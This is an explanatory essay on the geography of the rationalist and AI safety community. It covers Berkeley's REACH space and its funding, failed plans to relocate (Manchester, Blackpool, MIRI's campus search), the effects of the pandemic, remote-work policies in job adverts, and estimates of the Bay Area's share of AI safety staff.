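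He also objected to funders asking for a forecast of results, because an organiser who is trying something new does not know how it will turn out. If the funder insists, the organiser must either promise a plan that will probably change or stick to a bad plan to keep the promise. Work with benefits that are hard to count then goes unfunded, and somebody, usually a woman, does it for nothing. He wanted donors to pay Spikes for her time and financial risk as well as cover the rent.

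A critic in the comments replied that effective altruist funders did back speculative projects, including one on existential risk whose results could not have been predicted, and that the Centre might have judged REACH not worth the money. The critic added that the Bay Area already had plenty of shared houses, parties and conferences, so anyone who wanted more places to gather should build them where people had none. Mowshowitz took the refusal as proof that the Centre could not help build real communities, and doubted that it had ever been serious about a similar space in New York.

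Later events count against Mowshowitz's reading, since the Centre was evidently willing to help pay for a building in Berkeley. Spikes applied again that autumn, and in December the Centre gave REACH $14,000 towards the rent. She attributed the first refusal to a lack of data, which she could supply by then. But Hoffman was right that somebody had to keep the project going until there was data to show, and for the first two months one person did that without a salary from it.

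His claim about duty is harder to apply. It works well for an employer that brings a programmer to Berkeley, but the people with the least support were often those nobody had hired. A friend who persuaded someone to come may owe that person a good deal but usually cannot rent a building.

Spikes meanwhile turned to small donors, and in just over two weeks they pledged $2,500 a month. Together with income from two guest rooms, that barely covered the rent. A second funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also declined to fund REACH, partly because it was not yet a registered charity. Spikes took a part-time job to pay her own bills. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000 and wanted a decision on a year's lease by 1 July.

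With two days left to raise the money, Wild, Alexanian and Arnold (2018) asked in *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH* for another $2,260 a month or a lump sum of about $27,000. They declined to call it effective altruism because that depended on too many assumptions. Readers raised their pledges, including some who lived thousands of miles away and were unlikely ever to visit. Monthly pledges passed $5,000, which was enough for the rent but not for a manager, and Spikes signed a lease to the end of August 2019.

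One donor remarked that this was the third community institution in a few years to get funding only when it was about to close. Donors have a reason to wait, because a gift clearly matters most at that point, but the wait is miserable for whoever is liable for the rent.

### Was REACH worth the money?

Spikes, posting as stardust, reported 909 signed-in visits by about 300 people between 26 April and 30 August 2018. That is about 50 a week, which matches her hand count from April. She guessed that at most 80% of visitors signed in. At a rent of $4,500 to $6,000 a month, each visit cost between $16 and $27, not counting her labour or the income from the guest rooms.

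Spikes's community space offered three to six events a week, a place to work and somewhere for travellers to sleep. Spikes said that Berkeley had no EA meetups before she started hers. In a survey that July, users said they had made friends and found it less daunting to host an event. One lonely visitor joined a conversation there and left with company for dinner. These testimonials come from people who liked the space enough to answer, and Spikes chose which ones to publish. She admitted that she had not made it suitable for children, because the rooms were too small and let too much noise through.

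A visitor from Prague made the most detailed criticism of REACH. He asked what would have happened without it, and suggested that someone could have opened CFAR's office for evening events or paid group houses to take in travellers. He worried that lonely newcomers would settle for the easiest place to enter and never reach the private circles where they might gain more. He also thought that a shabby centre, visibly short of cash, reflected badly on people who said they wanted to change the world. He suggested that if a community of hundreds could not keep it open, perhaps most of them did not want it.

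Arnold answered that staffing the door at CFAR for 12 hours a day would cost about $40,000 a year, against $72,000 for REACH's rent, and that CFAR sometimes needed its office for its own work. He said REACH was valuable mainly because it removed small obstacles, since people rarely meet by chance in a place where they have to ring a bell. His reply is convincing about newcomers, who had nowhere else to go without an invitation, but less so about whether the community wanted REACH, because people with a full social life had little reason to pay for one. When the critic visited again later that year, he liked how REACH had changed.

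An open venue also has to decide whom to keep out. Hoffman withdrew his donation in November 2018 and gave his reasons in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*. In June, REACH had excluded a friend of his pending an investigation, without telling either of them the details, and months later he had heard of no progress. He accepted that people may exclude anyone they like from their own living room, but thought a community centre owed its members an explanation.

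Spikes replied that she had received further reports in confidence and had no experience of running an investigation. She had asked the man to stay away until there was a fair procedure, and had not called it a ban. She then organised an election for a panel to handle such cases, but the panel had to deal with a more urgent one first, and she regretted the delay. Group houses had mostly avoided this problem because a host can stop inviting someone without giving a reason. REACH could not do that, so a manager who was also working elsewhere to pay her rent had to judge such cases.

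More grants arrived that autumn, including $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, part of it for Spikes's salary, but REACH eventually closed. By January 2025, *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* was reporting that the community had "an entry problem". Many listed groups were dead, the last central directory had disappeared, and conversation had moved into private chats. Spikes had described much the same problem seven years earlier.

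Berkeley now has a much larger venue. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes Lighthaven, a downtown campus of about 30,000 square feet that hosts conferences, visiting researchers and other programmes. These activities suit people who already have a project or a ticket better than someone who knows nobody and has a free evening.

### When the best hosts have other work

According to *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, most senior or heavily involved members in Berkeley work on AI safety. This is why some residents complained that the work was draining Berkeley's own social life. Mowshowitz thought it mattered whether existential risk was the kind of emergency that justified neglecting everything else. He doubted that it was, since the field was not short of money and nobody knew how much time was left. Someone who expected disaster within a couple of years could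 reasonably disagree.

In a later essay, Arnold distinguished the Mission, the effort to secure a good future for humanity, above all by reducing existential risk, from the Village, the few hundred people who had come to live around it. Over ten years the Mission had acquired offices, staff and money, but hardly anyone had deliberately built a home for the people. He thought this was mostly for good reason, because capable people are rare and anyone who can organise a village can probably also do something about existential risk.

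He agreed with Constantin that the Mission had to be able to reject people and the Village had to look after its members but, unlike her, he wanted to keep the two connected. He had watched several groups of atheists try to build something like a church and fail because they had nothing in particular to gather around. But people in Berkeley had a single scale of status, from friendless newcomers to those who advised billionaires, and someone who cooked for 50 people every week got little credit on it. He wanted the Village to have a separate way to earn respect, and thought that people working on the Mission should spend some of their time maintaining the Village.

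One reader replied that joining work and home in this way was dangerous. People already find it hard to doubt a cause that pays their salary, and it is harder still if the cause also supplies their house and friends. The objection is especially serious for a group whose main work is judging how likely a catastrophe is, because members who changed their minds could lose their income, home and friends. Arnold agreed that this was the strongest case for a village with no mission at its centre, and answered that people should be able to decide the Mission was not for them without having wasted their years in Berkeley.

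Another reader had mostly given up on Berkeley as a village. She thought most of the people who came were bad at village life, and that the Mission itself had harmed some of them. A third said that most settlements in history were mining camps and garrisons, which emptied when the work was done, and that the ones people remember as close-knit villages had several trades and many marriages between families.

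Small contributions could still make a big difference. After the pandemic, one member began bringing food to gatherings, and people were overjoyed to pay for it. At a monthly event where she bought the food herself, people thanked her less within about six months, even though the food was getting better. She was unsure whether the arrangement could last.

Arnold did not recommend moving to Berkeley for the Village. He thought moving made the most sense for people who had a job there or already knew whom they would live with, and suggested that others try visiting for a few months. He also told anyone who decided to move to find a replacement at home first.

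## Why did plans to move the community out of the Bay Area fail?

Rationalists have suggested leaving Berkeley, usually for somewhere cheaper, for almost as long as they have lived there. In 2017 and 2018, two small ventures in the north of England tried to start afresh. In 2020 members debated moving the whole community, and MIRI spent much of the following winter and spring looking for a new home. None of these efforts produced a rival to Berkeley. The community never agreed on where to go. MIRI could have decided to move on its own, but it gave up mainly because it was no longer sure what it would need.

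### Manchester and Blackpool

The Kernel Project settled in Manchester in 2017. Its organiser, Bendini, had compared possible cities in a 15-page document, and he explained the choice in his essay *The Craft & The Community* (2017). He argued that life in Berkeley left people too tired and too short of money to do anything for the art of reasoning. His living costs in Manchester were slightly under £500 a month. The city had many employers outside the technology industry, which he hoped would help the group recruit more women, and its council was approving plenty of new housing. Most of the key members held British passports. He intended to stay long enough to see his grandchildren grow up there.

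Bendini expected few people to move from Berkeley to Manchester. He estimated that the Berkeley community had about 500 people and said he would be surprised if more than three of them moved within a year. One commenter explained that few would come because moving to another country is already a risk, and it looks worse if the project's founder thinks existing rationalists are doing almost everything wrong. A parent in the Bay Area had looked hard for somewhere cheaper, but had found nowhere else with friends who wanted to share a home and help bring up the children, so Manchester's low rent was not enough reason to move.

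A first group had moved by the time the essay appeared. Bendini did not say how many people it included, but it was probably a handful, since the later quarrel over unpaid rent and bills concerned a single rented house. The housemate who claimed the money and declared the project doomed was the tenant named on the lease. He said nobody else had been willing to sign anything. The others replied that he owed them money for damages and had opposed the project for the nine months they lived together. Whoever was right, the venture was too small to survive a falling-out between housemates. The group's page on the AI Alignment Forum, Kernel Project, still gives Manchester as its location and lists no events.

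The EA Hotel, in the seaside resort of Blackpool, lasted much longer. According to *EA Hotel Fundraiser 1* (2019), people had talked for years about moving somewhere cheap together, but no project had got started. Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought a 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000 without waiting for them to agree. He offered free room and board, housekeeping and a stipend to people doing EA work. Six months after opening, the hotel was full, with about 20 residents. Supporting them cost around £10,000 a month, or £6,000 a year each.

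The managers hoped to expand into the half-empty hotels along the rest of the street, which together could house over 300 people and make Blackpool "an EA hub on par with London and the Bay area". One supporter thought it might be better to open similar hotels in the United States and continental Europe than to enlarge this one. Colbourn was happy for anyone to do so, but expected that someone would first have to buy a building, as he had.

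The hotel is now a charity called CEEALAR. According to its Charity Commission register entry, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, it provides free or subsidised living arrangements to people who study, do research or work on charitable projects. CEEALAR says in a notice about its new executive director that it has expanded into the building next door, increased its capacity by 70% and hosted hundreds of people. But its application page describes a community of 15 to 20 residents, no more than in 2019.

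Residents also stay only temporarily. CEEALAR offers a first stay of up to six weeks, which residents can extend to a year at most, and asks them to contribute between nothing and £900 a month. One success story in its 2019 fundraiser is a resident leaving for a job at an EA organisation. By that standard the hotel can do well without Blackpool becoming a hub, because many of those jobs are in London or the Bay Area. It has succeeded as a cheap place to work for a few months, which didn't require anyone to persuade 100 friends to move there too.

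### The debate of autumn 2020

The pandemic made moving the whole community look possible for the first time, since people were working from home and many group houses had broken up. In September 2020, mingyuan, who had estimated the size of the Bay Area community, invited readers to argue for a new location. They named so many places, and cared about so many different things, that she made a spreadsheet with nearly 1,500 cells. She filled in what she could and asked others to do the rest.

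By November, according to her *Location Discussion Takeaways*, the most serious interest was in college towns such as Austin, Ann Arbor and Oxford, and in European cities including Berlin, Prague, Tallinn and London. The spreadsheet didn't settle the choice because people wanted incompatible things. Salaries tend to be lower in cheaper places, and people disagreed about whether wildfires or cold winters were worse.

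Mingyuan gave the most weight to two criteria she thought everyone shared, a thriving in-person community and a sense of safety. By safety she meant financial and reputational security as well as safety from crime. Some members wanted to leave because they feared political violence in the United States. She thought this violence very unlikely, and did not see why people who feared it would be safer in the American countryside, where politics can be just as polarised and more people own guns.

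The first criterion meant that a new location had to be somewhere others could easily follow. It needed enough suitable jobs for a couple of hundred newcomers, preferably without a large cut in pay, and enough people to befriend or date. It also had to be within about two hours' drive of an international airport. Visa requirements counted against leaving the United States, because most members already had the right to live there.

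She also wanted people to have what she called lines of retreat. A programmer in the Bay Area who falls out with an employer can find another job without losing their home or friends. In a village where MIRI was the only reason to live there, leaving the institute would mean losing both. People would be afraid to move there, and those who did might be afraid to disagree with their colleagues. This is probably her best argument against a rural move, because it would still apply if housing were free.

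MIRI was then considering moving to the Toronto area or to rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. Mingyuan and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. They were guessing about other people's plans, but even if the true number were several times higher, the community there would have been very small.

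She recommended that both MIRI and the community stay in the Bay Area. If California became too hostile to technology companies, or its fire season grew much longer, she recommended Boston, which had technology jobs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If they had to leave the country, she recommended Oxford, which was an hour from London by train and had the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on existential risk that has since closed.

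She was fairly sure that she disliked living in the Bay Area more than the average rationalist there did, and said she would probably move everyone to Oxford if she could do it by magic. She chose the Bay Area anyway because she cared more about keeping the community together. If enough people reason like this, everyone can end up staying in a place that few of them would have picked.

How cautious the community should be about moving depends on how much of it would survive a failed move. Habryka, who started the new version of LessWrong, suspected that the rationalist community would basically not exist without Berkeley. Mingyuan was not sure he was right. She thought local groups might have become more important without one large hub, and might have been stronger if Berkeley had not drawn people away from them. A reader agreed that New York, Boston and Seattle would still have had communities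 if MIRI had been in Oxford all along. They may be right about what would have happened if Berkeley had never become the centre, but that is weaker evidence of what would happen if hundreds of people who already depended on it scattered at once.

### MIRI's search for a campus

MIRI could move without getting hundreds of people to agree. In May 2021, it announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that it would move "with high probability" and might choose a place within six weeks. Staff had spent hundreds of hours on long lists of candidates and cut them to about 30 promising parts of the United States.

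MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It looked for at least 20 acres, and ideally more than 50, with usable buildings, permission to build more, quiet walks nearby, and a city close enough for restaurants, taxis and company. Property like that is rare, and although staff had heard good things about Madison, Wisconsin, they looked there for a while without finding a suitable site for sale. Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston also appealed to them but had no suitable site either.

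That left two small towns on opposite coasts:

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| Nearest large US city | Seattle, 80 to 120 minutes by car | New York, 65 to 75 minutes by train |
| In its favour | More to do in town; closer to contacts in the Bay Area | Access to New York; buildings that needed less work |
| Against it | Cloudy winters; few jobs | Ticks that carry Lyme disease; higher state taxes |

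MIRI was more interested in being near New York than near Seattle, and could imagine a chain of rationalist communities along the railway through the Hudson Valley. MIRI estimated in its announcement a 50% chance of moving to one of the two towns or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance of largely giving up on a campus and taking offices in a city such as Reno.

The first objection in the comments was about hiring. A reader who said they were not speaking for Open Philanthropy felt "pretty bad" about both towns because they were too far from major cities to attract good staff. Another comment was about couples who both need jobs, which they would find more easily in a big city. A student in Bellingham was keen for MIRI to come and described a friendly town with forests, mountains and cheap rents, but she said that most people who left did so because they could not find work.

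New Yorkers disagreed about whether Peekskill was really near New York. One said people could read or work during the hour on the train. Others, who had lived about that far out, said the door-to-door trip took two hours or more and that they had usually stayed home. A colleague of the post's author estimated that a hotel room in Manhattan every Saturday night would cost about $1,000 a month.

Seattle's dark winters were a more personal problem. One person who expected to join the move had severe seasonal depression and saw about a 40% chance of giving up after a year or two near the city. They had kept quiet to avoid complicating the decision, and spoke up only after a stranger who had lived there described being worn down by months without sun. MIRI might otherwise have bought the land before finding out.

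Other readers said they would come if enough people went first. One, who would have been happy in Austin or New York anyway, put the chance of moving quickly at 80% if a hub began to form in either city. The same reader thought a move to any of the other finalists was more likely than not, but mostly on condition that a community formed there. A Brooklyn resident who planned to have children could imagine moving to Peekskill if enough rationalist parents settled there and shared the childcare. MIRI could not be sure that any of them would move, and its list of the biggest open questions about the two towns included how many rationalists might want to live there.

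On 28 June, Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay unless a new reason to move came up. The main reason was that MIRI was unsure about its research strategy, which it had been reconsidering since December. It did not want to take on the large cost of moving based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It also planned to rely less on its Berkeley office over the next 12 months, and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

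Meanwhile, both towns had come to look worse. Bellingham seemed too isolated, and its low winter light worried MIRI more than before. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. When MIRI ended the search, it was still investigating how likely its staff were to suffer lasting harm from the disease.

Borgeson said the comments had been important, but he did not list hiring or partners' jobs among the reasons, except perhaps as part of Bellingham's isolation. His account is believable because the objections applied to only two towns, and MIRI could have avoided them by choosing Boston or Austin. Doubt about what the institute would be doing in a few years was a reason not to buy a campus anywhere.

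MIRI's search was also a poor way to move the community, and MIRI had not designed it for that. MIRI wanted seclusion for its researchers, while everyone else needed the jobs and social life of a city. MIRI was the only employer ready to go first, but it was looking for the kind of place where the fewest people would follow.

### Four hundred people and ten places

An invented example shows why a community can fail to leave even when many of its members want to. Suppose 400 people live in the Bay Area and half of them would move. They divide evenly between ten favourite places, and each of them insists on having about 100 rationalists in the new city. Each place then attracts:

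200 ÷ 10 = 20 people

This is 80 fewer than the move needs, so all 200 stay. Staying requires no agreement, so it happens even if nobody likes the Bay Area or argues for it.

Compromise helps, but people would need to compromise a lot. If everyone would accept three of the ten places, and the choices were still evenly spread, each place would have 60 willing people. Each person would have to accept five for every place to reach 100, and the group would still have to pick one. Real preferences are less even, and a clear favourite would need less compromise, but the 2020 debate had no clear favourite.

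Another difficulty is that someone has to move first. The first to arrive give up their homes, and perhaps their jobs, to live in a city where they have almost no friends, without knowing whether anyone else will come. Each person therefore does better to wait, as the readers interested in Peekskill and Austin did. One commenter on MIRI's plans could not think of a community that had successfully moved all together by choice.

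A large employer can break the deadlock if it makes one place the obvious choice and brings enough of the first residents with it. If MIRI had moved to New Hampshire with 20 or 30 staff, and the five people on mingyuan's list had followed, the new community would still have had fewer than 40 members, so people who wanted 100 would have stayed in Berkeley.

### Pledges, second hubs and shorter moves

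A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign it removes the risk of arriving alone. In the 2020 discussion, one participant offered $100,000 towards land in a Wyoming county of about 2,000 people if enough others were interested. But having a separate pledge for each place doesn't resolve disagreement about where to move. In the example, ten separate pledges would each collect 20 signatures, too few for any of them to take effect.

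The signers could instead promise to go wherever the majority chose. The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, tried roughly this. Its supporters agreed that once 20,000 people had signed, they would all move to one American state within five years. They settled where to go by voting for New Hampshire in 2003, but collecting the signatures took until 2016, and five years later most of the signers still had not moved. If only a third of rationalist signers kept such a promise, a new hub of 100 would need 300 signatures, and only 200 people in the example are willing to leave. A deposit that people lost by staying would make the promise more reliable, but fewer people would sign.

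A second hub is more practical because it doesn't require everyone to leave Berkeley, or even most people to agree. It still needs enough members in one city, so it makes sense to build on an existing group. If a hub needs 100 people, 20 movers are enough only in a city that already has about 80, so Boston or New York was a much better prospect than Bellingham or Blackpool. Berkeley would lose only a twentieth of its members, but the loss would do more harm if the 20 included several of its best organisers, as other cities had found.

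Mingyuan wanted the community to support secondary hubs regardless of where MIRI ended up, and mentioned Prague, where CFAR had been running several workshops a year and training Czech instructors. People from elsewhere in the European Union could also move to Prague far more easily than to California. She admitted that she had no concrete plan. Others suggested ways to keep the hubs in touch, such as having staff from Bay Area organisations live near another group for a couple of months. These visits would bring experienced people to a local group but would not give anyone a reason to stay permanently.

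The easiest move would have been within the Bay Area. People could have kept their jobs and still seen friends who stayed behind, so they would not have needed 100 others to go with them. Mingyuan thought MIRI and a good number of members could probably move to the South Bay without much disruption, and researchers who wanted quiet could live in Moraga, a suburb in the hills east of Berkeley. One reader would have joined a move to the South Bay because they considered it nicer and cheaper.

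A shorter move could have taken people away from Berkeley's crime and noise, but not from California's taxes or fire season. Habryka and a few others drove out to look at Moraga and found that most houses had only about two bedrooms and were roughly five times as far apart as in Berkeley, which had large houses within walking distance of each other. Moraga had no pavements, and its shops had nowhere to sit. They concluded that people would hardly see one another unless everyone had a car and made a constant effort.

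## What did the pandemic and remote work change?

The pandemic scattered much of Berkeley's rationalist community within about six months. Studying AI safety from anywhere also became easier, because organisers set up online courses and kept running them after people could meet again. Jobs changed less. In 2025 and 2026, MIRI and several newer Berkeley organisations advertised office-based jobs, and some would consider only exceptional candidates for remote work.

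### Leaving in 2020

In September 2020 mingyuan wrote that most of the rationalist houses she knew had moved or dissolved. If she meant the 38 Bay Area houses she counted that November in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, at least 20 had, or about 100 people at her assumed five per house. The number who left the Bay Area could be lower, because some of these people may have moved only a few streets, or higher, because the estimate leaves out anyone who left without having lived in a group house.

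Some rationalists left Berkeley during the pandemic, when work and school had gone online, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and people couldn't see their friends anyway. A fair number stayed, and Mingyuan thought most of them did so because they still had friends there, hoped the others would come back, and didn't know where else to go.

One independent researcher replied that he had moved to Las Vegas three months earlier. His girlfriend needed to live in the United States, and Las Vegas was the closest city to the Bay Area with roughly normal American housing prices. Their new flat had 50% more space for about half the rent. In California he would have had to think about money within a year, and he said that not having to do so in Las Vegas let him explore very different research directions.

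A hypothetical researcher with $42,000 in savings who spends $2,000 a month on rent and $1,500 on everything else can last 12 months. If the rent falls to $1,000, the same savings last almost 17 months. A researcher on a salary also benefits from lower rent, but it doesn't determine how long they can keep doing research.

Another reader, who had lived in Las Vegas for about four years, had once tried to start a LessWrong meetup there, but nobody came. The reader also warned that it was too hot to be outside during the day for three or four months of the year.

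Two AI safety researchers sharing a house in Reno, Nevada, offered their empty room for $400 a month, when a room in a Berkeley group house cost about $1,000. Nevada also has no state income tax. A bus to the Bay Area cost about $20 and took around eight hours, with power and wifi. The two had apparently settled in Reno before the pandemic, so cheap rent had already attracted some researchers there while others were still in Berkeley.

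The room was still available in September 2021. The researchers admitted that they had not tried very hard to fill it, so the vacancy is weak evidence about demand. But their offer had appeared in a long discussion about where to live, among people who were unusually free to move.

### What the organisations did

MIRI largely moved its operations to more rural areas in March 2020 and relied more on remote work, according to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). It acquired a rural residence for any staff who wanted to avoid cities. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, about $600,000 above its central estimate, mostly because it relocated staff and took precautions against the virus.

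Many MIRI researchers spent the year living and working together in small quarantine groups. They reported surprisingly large benefits from being somewhere quieter with several colleagues. MIRI compared this to research retreats, which often produce unusually good conversations. It wanted to keep that quality permanently, which was one reason it looked for a campus.

The experience is poor evidence for remote work, because these researchers were seeing more of their colleagues after leaving Berkeley. Staff felt they were testing ideas faster and changing direction sooner, but it is hard to say how much the arrangement improved their research. Their biggest change was abandoning the main research programme they had begun in 2017, which MIRI's director said had "largely failed". MIRI was already disappointed with its concrete results in December 2019, so the move didn't cause the failure. Dropping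 a failing programme quickly is useful, but it isn't evidence that the next one will go better.

*MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* announced in June 2021 that MIRI planned to rely less on its Berkeley office for a year, but it is unclear what came of the plan. A contributor to the wiki page *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* asked whether MIRI had closed its offices and become a remote organisation, but did not know of any good public information. In 2021 or 2022, while some of its own staff were free to live elsewhere, MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for other organisations working on existential risk from AI, such as Redwood Research.

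MIRI later wanted people in Berkeley again. In September 2025 it advertised a research post and said it preferred someone in the Berkeley office. By June 2026 it was listing a manager's post as in-office, with remote or hybrid work possible for exceptional candidates. These were different jobs, so the firmer wording may not mean that the policy had changed.

The LessWrong team shared administration with CFAR and did not want to be separated from CFAR or MIRI. In 2020 one of its members wrote that he would "massively prefer" moving with them to moving away from them, both personally and for the team. Raymond Arnold was planning an essay on whether the community should put remote members first, but he also thought it needed a place where people could meet. CFAR depended on people travelling to its workshops, and it ran few introductory ones between 2020 and 2025. So for several years, far fewer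 people from other cities had the experience that had sent Gaensbauer's friends home to Vancouver excited about California.

### Meetups, solstices and courses

Scott Alexander's worldwide round of meetups did not take place in 2020. Berlin's rationalists met monthly in a park, keeping their distance from one another, and did not hold their usual community weekend in person. By mid-2021 the New York group was holding meetups again, mostly indoors and only for vaccinated people. That autumn's worldwide round was much larger than the last one before the pandemic, so Alexander's readers had not lost interest in meeting.

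The winter solstice gathering was harder to move online because people sing together at it, and the delay on a video call prevents them from keeping in time. In December 2020 members used software that arranged singers in a chain, so that each heard only the people earlier in it. In-person solstices have since returned.

One member wrote in 2020 that the pandemic had taught them they didn't need a big physical community, but that they were "100% uninterested in virtual replacements". They wanted between 7 and 200 people living on the same street or very close by, and thought a group of about 20 would be stronger than one of 100. Their preference for a small group is an argument against needing to be in Berkeley.

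Courses and research programmes lasted better online than meetups did, because a small group can discuss a paper well enough on a video call, whereas people go to meetups largely for the company. In summer 2021 the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran an online course on the safety of advanced AI for about 170 people, who discussed set readings in small groups. The course's successor, BlueDot Impact, has since taught thousands of people. AI Safety Camp, which had brought teams of new researchers together in one place, moved online in 2020 and has stayed online.

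Someone in Melbourne could now learn the basics of AI safety and try a research project online, without flying to California. Online courses made the field easier to enter, but they can also introduce students to employers in Berkeley. Participant numbers don't show how many students later found jobs or where they had to live to take them.

### Coming back

Nobody seems to have counted how many rationalists returned to Berkeley after 2021. The community was active there again by 2023, when maia reported that San Francisco's rationalists were leaving for Berkeley and Oakland. But some of the people at its dinners and parties had probably arrived since the pandemic, so this activity doesn't show that the old members had come back.

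Returning was much easier to coordinate than moving somewhere new, because people who wanted to live near one another again already knew where to go. Some of their friends had never left, and the organisations were still there. Mingyuan describes people waiting for the others to come back, which suggests that each person who did gave someone else a reason to return.

Jobs were another reason to be in the Bay Area. In the 2020 discussion, Alexander argued that MIRI could persuade a top programmer to move there more easily than to Blackpool or Phoenix, and could pay enough to make up for the cost of housing. He thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways, and that existing members should be somewhere else if the only aim were to make them happy. But he still expected it to be better for recruitment, despite the virus and the wildfires.

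Remote work could draw people to Berkeley as well as away from it. The economist Robin Hanson predicted that people whose jobs no longer forced them to move would choose where to live more for family, friends and leisure. Someone whose friends had all lived in Berkeley might go back, even with an employer in another city. One member and their partner, by contrast, were thinking of leaving Berkeley for somewhere like Columbus or Louisville, mainly because of the cost of living and the political climate. Their families also lived in the Midwest.

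Another reader concluded that no single place needed to be the centre, and that people could rely on a local group for their human needs while working on projects with people in other cities. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan hoped for something similar and expected exchanges between cities to become much easier if people remained free to live where they liked. This would help a researcher outside the Bay Area only if employers were also willing to hire people who didn't move.

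### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

Job adverts show where employers want new staff to work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advertised for a *Comms Officer (AI)* and for *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026). METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical and machine-learning research. CivAI, which demonstrates the risks of AI, advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff (Berkeley, CA)*. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, advertised for a *Senior Communications Manager* and a *Research Scientist*. The Center for AI Safety is across the bay in San Francisco.

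| Employer | Post | Where the employer wanted people to work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Manager | Berkeley office; remote or hybrid possible for exceptional candidates |
| METR | Technical staff | Berkeley office three to five days a week, with some flexibility |
| ARC | Researcher | Preferably full time in the Berkeley office; remote open to discussion |
| CivAI | Technical staff | Berkeley office; remote perhaps possible for exceptional candidates |
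| CAIS | Programme staff | San Francisco office |
| FAR.AI | Communications manager | Berkeley, or remote in a time zone compatible with the US |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | Berkeley, Singapore or remote |
| Coefficient Giving | AI communications | Remote possible; strong preference for the Bay Area |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmakers and generalists | Remote, anywhere |

These employers all have a base in the Bay Area, so the table doesn't show how easily someone could find work with an organisation elsewhere. Adverts also describe what employers hope for, and the people they hire may negotiate different terms. METR's wording varied between adverts. Its *Senior Software Engineer* advert offered Berkeley or hybrid work, with remote work for exceptional candidates, while its advert for research engineers and scientists simply listed remote work as a third option.

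Remote jobs can still require regular travel. Coefficient Giving's staff outside San Francisco generally travel there two to four times a year. For the communications post, which had a deadline in January 2026, it would pay towards a move to the Bay Area, but it would also consider people elsewhere who were willing to visit at least four times a year. It offers cost-of-living adjustments, relocation help and office perks to those who work from its established hubs, so someone who moves to a cheaper city may have lower pay as well as lower rent.

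Time zones can matter as much as travel. The job required applicants outside the United States to share at least five working hours a day with the American east coast. In Vancouver, this could mean working from nine in the morning until two in the afternoon. In Melbourne in January, the latest possible five hours would be from four until nine in the morning, assuming a nine-to-five day on the east coast. People in both cities could apply, but few Australians would want to work those hours for long.

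FAR.AI was more flexible about research. It could hire staff outside the United States and Singapore as contractors, or through a company that legally employed them in their own country on its behalf. This helps people who cannot get an American visa.

Remote work has therefore opened some jobs to more people, especially experienced researchers and people who work on grants or communications. It has helped newcomers to technical research less. They have the most to learn from colleagues and the least evidence that they are exceptional, and METR, MIRI and CivAI all preferred to have technical or research staff in Berkeley. For many newcomers, an online course probably postponed the move until they got a job. METR helps with relocation, and according to METR's *Careers*, it often invites applicants to an in-person trial of about two days and pays for their travel. ARC also takes visiting researchers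 for one to three months, so people can work in Berkeley before deciding whether to live there.

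## How much AI safety work is in the Bay Area today?

The Bay Area probably has between a third and three fifths of the people who work on AI safety at specialist organisations or in the big AI companies' safety teams. The estimate is rough because the counts behind it cover different groups of people, and some record employers but not cities. It also depends heavily on how many staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are included.

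### Effective altruists

Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, a survey of people in effective altruism, found that London had the most respondents (6.7%), ahead of the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the Bay Area was first (6.3%) and London second (5.6%).

The change is small and may not be real. Elsey and Moss warn against treating a change in a hub's share as growth or decline, because local leaders differ in how hard they press people to take the survey. They also found that few respondents in London, and especially few in the Bay Area, belonged to a local EA group. Reminders from group organisers may therefore have reached fewer people there, so the survey may undercount both places.

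London's lead looks a little more solid among committed members. About 49% of its respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, and those people make up 3.3% of everyone in the survey. For the Bay Area to match that share, 58% of its respondents would have to be in the same category.

The survey is a poor measure of AI safety work. It includes students, people with ordinary jobs and people who care mainly about global poverty, and it misses safety researchers who don't think of themselves as effective altruists. The Bay Area's share of AI safety jobs could be much larger than its 5.7% share in the survey.

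### Specialist organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that focus on the safety of advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, and estimates each one's full-time staff. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary, the total is about 1,100 people, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and policy.

The list gives employers but not cities, though many of the employers have a well-known base. The table sorts 14 neighbouring entries from the list by where each organisation is based. All 14 organisations were founded in 2022 or 2023.

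| Base | Organisations | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | METR, FAR.AI | 46 |
| London | Apollo Research, Conjecture, London Initiative for Safe AI | 39 |
| Boston area | Three university groups | 22 |
| Oxford | Aligned AI | 2 |
| Remote, split or unclear | Apart Research, Timaeus, Epoch AI, Dovetail Research, PIBBSS | 53 |

Berkeley has two of the 14 organisations (14%) but 46 of the 162 staff (28%), because METR is the largest employer in the group. Counting organisations rather than staff therefore makes the Bay Area look half as important.

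The last row could change both figures. Apart Research accounts for 30 of the row's 53 people and works with researchers in many countries. If the other four organisations in the row were entirely in the Bay Area, the region would have 43% of both the organisations and the staff. The true share for these 14 organisations is probably between 28% and 43%.

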